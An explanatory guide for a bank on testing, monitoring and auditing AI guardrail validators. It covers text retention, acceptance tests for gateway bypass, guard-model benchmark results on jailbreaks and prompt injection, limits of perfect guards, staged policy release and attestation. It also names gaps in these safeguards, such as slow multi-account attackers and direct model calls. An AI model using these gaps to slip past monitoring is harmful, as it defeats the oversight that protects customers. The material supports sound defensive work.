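A random sample of allowed texts takes little storage, but it contains few attacks. If the validator misses 200 harmful texts a day, a sample of one allowed text in 1,000 will include one of them about every five days.

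The 24-hour store of all texts is more useful. When five of a customer's messages are blocked within an hour, an alert prompts a program to copy that customer's texts from the past day into a case file, which analysts can read for 90 days. The file includes any variation of an attack that got through as well as the ones that failed. An attacker who works slowly, or from many accounts, may still escape notice. The same store holds the texts that the judge re-examines after an outage. At any moment the bank has about 2.3 million full texts outside its case files, or 4% of the 60 million it would have if it kept everything for 30 days.

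Anthropic and OpenAI have designed similar compromises for their own monitoring. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, text can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse recent traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer then has to staff the alert queue. Under OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and customers can choose to share the text when appealing.

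Both designs, like the bank's 24-hour store, still need software that can read the text. An intruder who took over that software could read a day's messages, so the software should run separately from the validator and hold no other data.

#### Appeals and human review

If a customer quotes a reference number within 30 days, an analyst can read the original message. After 30 days, the analyst can ask the customer to describe the message, then run a similar text through the test validator under the old policy version. Late appeals are less certain because the judge may not give the same verdict again.

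Nobody can review every block, because reading 11,790 texts a day at one minute each would take 197 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 200 takes a little over three hours and would normally estimate the share of mistaken blocks to within about five percentage points. Redacted excerpts are enough for most of this work, so the policy owner can do it.

To protect full texts, the bank can copy the controls Anthropic applies to its own staff. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. At the bank, an analyst would enter a reference number and a reason, and the system would show only that text. Every week, the auditor would compare the access log with the list of open cases. An analyst who had five open cases but opened 60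 texts in a day would have to explain why.

The review page should display every message as plain text and never run code or load links from it, because some messages come from attackers. If the bank uses an AI model to summarise cases, that model will read the same hostile messages, so it should have no tools and no access to other customers' records.

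## Testing a validator before relying on it

The bank's protections now depend on many separate settings, from the firewall rule in front of the models to the expiry date on stored text. Ordinary traffic looks the same whether or not these settings work, so the bank has to trigger each kind of failure itself before customers depend on the assistant.

### The acceptance test

The engineers run the test on a staging system, a full copy of production with invented customers, and then repeat the first and last steps in production. The order matters because an early failure can make later results worthless. For instance, if an application can call the model directly, how well the gateway handles a timeout hardly matters.

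| Step | Method | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the model directly | Call it without the gateway from the application's server, a developer's laptop and a scheduled job, using every old key the team can find | Every direct call fails, and the same call through the gateway works | Any reply from the model, even a complaint about the request's format |
| 2. Use bad credentials | Call the validator with no key, an expired key and a key for the wrong role | A 401 or 403 error, and no setting changes | A verdict, or a setting that changes despite the error |
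| 3. Cut the connection and delay the verdict | Disconnect the validator during a conversation, then make it answer after 10 seconds, then make it return a server error | The gateway stops waiting at its limit, records the text as unchecked and applies the rule for that action | The log shows "allow", or the gateway hangs |
| 4. Send malformed and oversized input | Send empty texts, broken characters, wrong field types, unlisted file types and texts just over the limit | A 400 error, and the next normal request works | A 500 error, a restart, or a recorded length shorter than the text sent |
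| 5. Compare refusals | Trigger 200 blocks by a fixed rule and 200 by the judge | The same wording, headers and size, with no measurable difference in timing | Any difference other than the reference number |
| 6. Search for marked secrets | Put a different invented secret in a message, a request header and the validator's settings, then search all responses and logs | The message's secret appears only where the retention rules allow it, and the others appear nowhere | A secret in any other place |
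| 7. Match answers to verdicts | Compare a day of the model's own call records with the validator's records | Every answer a customer received has an earlier verdict that permits the same text | An answer with no verdict, or with a later one |

A failed direct call to the model proves little on its own, because a mistyped address also fails, so the same call has to work through the gateway. A format error from the direct call is a bad sign because it usually means that the model's provider accepted the key. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) warns that background tasks may still have permission to call the model directly. The engineers should also test the batch, streaming and speech routes, since gateways often treat these differently.

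The canteen menu server's certificate suits the wrong-role test because the bank's own certificate authority signed it. The engineers should also give that certificate to a fake validator and point the gateway at the fake validator. The gateway must refuse the connection before it sends any text.

During the delay test, an "allow" that arrives after the time limit must not release the text. AI in Testing Daily also suggests testing with a single conversation that contains a blocked question, a harmless question with a blocked answer, and a forbidden tool call. Some applications handle a blocked question well but break when the block comes after the model has written its answer. Test software can miss such failures. Promptfoo, for example, can report that Model Armor flagged a question, but not whether anything stopped it, so engineers also need to check the model's log.

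Comparing timings takes many attempts because network delays vary. If reply times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the difference between two averages of 200 replies has a standard error of:

50 × √(2/200) = 5 milliseconds

The test can detect a gap of about 10 milliseconds or more. The 400 blocks should also set off the analysts' alert for repeated blocks, so the test checks that alert too.

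The engineers should plant the secrets before the first step, so that the secrets are in place for every error they provoke. If they use a different secret in each place, they can tell where a leak started. They should also search for encoded versions, because logs don't always store text in readable form.

The bank has to match every answer to a verdict, not just a sample. About half of its 2,000,000 daily texts are answers. If one answer in 10,000 skipped its check, customers would receive about 100 unchecked answers a day, but a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain none of them about 90% of the time. The matching must start from the model's own records, because the gateway can't log calls that bypass it.

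### Security tests and detection tests

The acceptance test is a security test that checks whether texts can bypass the validator, whether the gateway enforces its verdicts, and whether outsiders can interfere. Each question has a yes or no answer, and a single counterexample fails the test. A validator that returned "allow" for every text would therefore pass most of the test, and would fail the comparison of refusals only because it never refuses anything.

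A detection test measures the share of harmful texts the validator catches and the share of harmless texts it wrongly blocks, called the false-alarm rate. Both rates apply only to texts like those in the test. The bank needs both because harmless texts are so common that even a small false-alarm rate means most blocked texts are harmless.

### Detection on familiar and new texts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available models on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3% of them correctly. It scored 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on the 145 prompts written for the study.

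Nearly all the new prompts were harmful, while more than a third of the public ones were harmless, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But this difference doesn't explain the drop, because Young's totals imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only 29–36% of the harmful new ones.

The size of the drop is uncertain. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, and the study's own prompts may favour the kinds of attack that Young expected to succeed. All the prompts were single messages in English. Young also can't tell whether the models had seen the public prompts in training or had only learned their style.

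Young recommends judging validators mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. By that measure the best was IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose score fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. But a validator that guessed at random would score about 50% on both sets of prompts and show no drop, so the bank should look at the score on new prompts as well as the drop.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and a model from NVIDIA also answered the prompt instead of judging it in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses, respectively. The bank's gateway would record these responses as unchecked, and a test report should count them separately from wrong verdicts.

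#### Newer results

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers without any vendor's involvement. Qwen3Guard-8B did much better here, catching 94.9% of harmful requests at its strict setting and flagging none of the 300 harmless ones. But these requests were deliberately clear-cut, and the bank's customers will send many borderline ones.

Even on clear-cut texts, a validator that raises no false alarms in 300 tests could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of texts. At the bank, that would be about 20,000 mistaken blocks a day.

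The best type of validator depended on the task. Every specialised detector had an average false-alarm rate above 25% on harmless requests worded like attacks, while the median for general-purpose models was 14.2%. But for prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions meant to take over the model, a small detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, although the researchers had asked those models to look for harm, not injection. The bank might use a general-purpose judge for customers' questions and a specialised detector for documents and tool results.

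Other tests give very different figures for the same products. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four specialised models with general-purpose ones. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tests Meta's Llama Guard on ordinary harmful content and on injections aimed at agents. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compare their own company's product, DKnownAI Guard, with three competitors, including Lakera Guard.

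| Validator | Test | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Young, all prompts | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *Safety-Flag* | 65.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *What Can Be Enforced?*, harmful content | 85% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | *What Can Be Enforced?*, injections aimed at agents | 54% | 10% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
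| Lakera Guard | Li and colleagues | 95.3% | 12.7% |

Different definitions and settings probably explain much of the gap in Lakera Guard's results. Waibl and colleagues used its default setting and counted a harmless request as harmless even when it was worded like an attack. The comparison by DKnownAI's developers counted only Lakera's high-confidence detections as blocks. Test results can even differ on whether a model blocks too little or too much. Google's ShieldGemma models let most harmful prompts through in Young's test, but *TRACE* (2026) found that they mainly blocked too much.

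#### Why familiar texts inflate scores

Developers often pool texts from several collections, train a classifier on some of the texts and test it on the rest. Fomin (2026) did this with 18 collections in *When Benchmarks Lie* and got an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random malicious text as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When Fomin instead held out one whole collection at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier ranked about 88 in 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order, up from 4.

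A classifier can do well on the mixed test partly by recognising where a text came from. If one collection contains only attacks and another only office emails, the classifier can tell them apart by their formatting. In Fomin's data, a second classifier correctly identified a text's collection 96.6% of the time. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, notes that leaving out whole collections doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

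*Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, reported scores only after searching six public test sets for texts that were also in the training data. The developers rejected two sets and removed the matches from two others, including 149 of the 1,000 texts in one set. This simple check reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it, because a search for exact matches misses reworded texts.

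#### The bank's own test

The bank needs a private test set that no vendor has seen. With 1,000 harmful texts, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 points. With 10,000 harmless texts, if the measured false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the true rate could be from 0.36% to 0.64%, or about 7,200 to 12,800 mistaken blocks a day.

The fraud team's old cases can supply some of the harmful texts. Harmless ones are harder to get, because staff can't read ordinary conversations under the bank's retention rules. Consenting customers can provide some, and call-centre staff can write others. The bank should use at least one source only for testing, as Fomin did with whole collections.

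The test texts also shouldn't come from a model related to the validator's judge. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from Mistral scored suspiciously well, about 97%, on a set that included texts written by another Mistral model. After the researchers had those texts paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

Statistical methods can turn a test like this into a formal guarantee. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to choose a judge's instructions so that the rate of missed attacks stays below a set level. But the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who adapt or traffic that changes, and the bank has to expect both.

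### When a perfect validator is impossible

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove when a validator can avoid all errors. They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a perfect guard as a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every other one. If the model can produce every finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a given text is forbidden.

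If the policy is decidable, that algorithm is itself the perfect guard. The proof in the other direction turns a perfect guard into an algorithm:

1. Take any text, and suppose that a perfect guard exists.
2. Run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces that text. The search always ends, because every text is a possible output.
3. Give the guard the text and the prompt. Its verdict settles whether the text is forbidden.

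If no algorithm can decide the policy, no guard can be perfect. Any guard must then make infinitely many errors, since a finite number could be fixed with a list of exceptions. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

An algorithm can always determine whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether running it would delete a file. Adding a deletion to the end of a program that otherwise deletes nothing creates a program that deletes a file if and only if the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes.

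The bank's assistant limits the length of its answers, so the number of possible answers is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, as a table with a verdict for each answer. But with 100 different characters and a limit of 2,000 characters per answer, the table would need more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ entries, and the theorem doesn't show whether there is a practical alternative. It also doesn't show that a policy against misleading customers is undecidable, because the result about readers applies only to an idealised reader who carries out any instructions exactly.

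The theorem also gives no minimum error rate. Infinitely many wrong verdicts could affect one real text in a billion or one in three, so the bank still has to measure. Even a low average rate is limited comfort when attackers choose the texts. Amer and colleagues calculate that the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses that are hostile, σ is the chance that a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss each time. If one use in 1,000 is hostile, one hostile use in 10 succeeds and each success costs $50, the loss is half a cent per use, or $5,000 per million uses.

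The paper recommends that a policy state which error rates are acceptable, for what traffic and against which attackers. It also shows that a program can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it can observe every action and stop any of them. The bank's enforcement point in front of the payment system can perfectly enforce rules such as "no transfer without a valid verdict", even though the verdict may be wrong.

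### Changes after launch

#### CrowdStrike's approved file

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs deep inside Windows on customers' computers. The company regularly sends it small content files that describe new attack patterns, and a program called the Content Validator checks each file before release. The validator examines configuration data instead of conversations, but CrowdStrike relied on its approval much as the bank relies on a verdict.

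CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of content file had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to match against them. The validator was designed for 21. The mismatch did no harm for more than four months because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard in that field.

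On 19 July 2024, a new CrowdStrike file required a specific value in the last field. The validator approved the file, the sensor tried to read a value that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through* reported that the outage grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks and hospitals.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the company's reasons for releasing the file: a stress test in March, the success of earlier files, and trust in the validator. The company released new sensor versions in stages, but not content files. Withdrawing the file after 78 minutes protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to be back online.

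CrowdStrike has since added a test for each field with a specific value, a check in the sensor for missing values, and staged release for content files. The bank should likewise load each new policy into the same validator software that production uses and, for each rule, send at least one text that should trigger it. A program that only checks whether a policy file looks correct may be built on the same mistaken assumptions as the file.

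#### Releasing a new policy

1. **Test.** The engineers run the bank's private test set against the old and new policies and record both version numbers with the results.
2. **Observe.** For a day, the validator applies both policies to a tenth of the traffic, about 200,000 texts, but only the old policy's verdicts count. Staff review a sample of the redacted texts on which the two disagree.
3. **Enforce gradually.** The new policy takes effect for 1% of customers, then 5%, 25% and finally everyone. The gateway selects customers by their random identifiers, so nobody switches between policies in the middle of a conversation.
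4. **Roll back.** If the share of blocked texts doubles, or more than 0.5% of texts go unchecked, the gateway automatically returns to the old policy, which stays loaded for at least a week.

Gradual release quickly exposes a rule that blocks everything, but it is much worse at detecting missed attacks. In an hour, 1% of the bank's traffic is about 833 texts, and on average fewer than one of them is harmful, so the bank has to measure missed attacks with its private test set.

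Urgent fraud rules can't wait a day for observation, so the bank can skip that step and still start with a small share of its customers. Rolling back a faulty policy doesn't undo what it let through, so the judge should then recheck the texts that policy allowed. The bank still has those texts if it acts within 24 hours.

A hosted judge can change even when the bank makes no changes of its own, because the provider may update the model. The bank should request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run a few hundred of its test texts through the judge every night to detect changes.

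### Audits, vendor claims and attestation

#### Vendor claims

A vendor's test can establish how its product handled particular texts under particular settings. The comparison by DKnownAI's developers ranks their product first for both catching attacks and passing harmless texts. It passed 150 of the 166 harmless texts and Amazon's product passed 149, so a single text decided the second ranking. The developers took all the harmless texts from collections of attacks and relabelled them, so these texts don't resemble a bank's ordinary traffic.

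Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* suggests asking vendors which attacks and thresholds an accuracy figure covers, whether the attackers in the test could adapt, and whether an independent party confirmed the result. Mindgard sells testing, so it has an interest in the answers, but the questions are sensible. The bank should also get permission to run its own attacks before signing a contract. Young left out commercial services because their terms restricted such tests.

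#### Audits

An audit can establish what independent reviewers found in a particular version, and it can uncover problems the builders missed because of their own assumptions. But it doesn't cover later changes. CrowdStrike put every new version of its sensor through Microsoft's certification programme, which tested it with the content files current at the time, but the file that caused the outage was released later.

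The bank should therefore ask the auditor exactly which versions, settings and dates the audit covered, and whether it examined the policy as well as the software. An audit of access controls does not show how well the validator detects problems.

#### Hardware attestation

Attestation can provide evidence that a particular check ran. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's own operating system. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents:

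1. The hardware computes a hash of the validator's code as it loads the code into the isolated environment.
2. The agent answers a question, with the validator checking its work.
3. The environment produces a signed document that contains the hash of the code and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The user verifies the signature, compares the first hash with one computed from the published code, and compares the second with the text received.

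The researchers altered the validator's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times. Verification detected every change. The isolated environment made checks and answers 25–38% slower, and producing the signed document added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one, mainly because it needed more memory.

The proof shows which code ran, but the verdict can still be wrong. In the same experiments, the attested validator, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe texts. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety. *KNOX* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents' tool calls. Its attestation can show that every applicable check ran before an action. If a judge made the decision, the attestation can also show which judge it was, along with its input and output. Checking whether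 the judge was right still requires detection tests.

Attestation evidence is also only as good as the isolation technology, the freshness of the list of expected hashes and the hardware maker's own systems, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. *Crossroads* (2026) cites attacks on commercial hardware that allowed forged attestations.

For a validator on the bank's own machines, attestation probably adds too little to the signed verdicts to be worth using. It is more useful when another company runs the validator, because the bank can then verify which version checked a text instead of relying on the vendor's word. The vendor would have to publish the code or let an auditor compute the expected hash. If the code sends texts to a hosted judge, the attestation covers that code but not the judge model.
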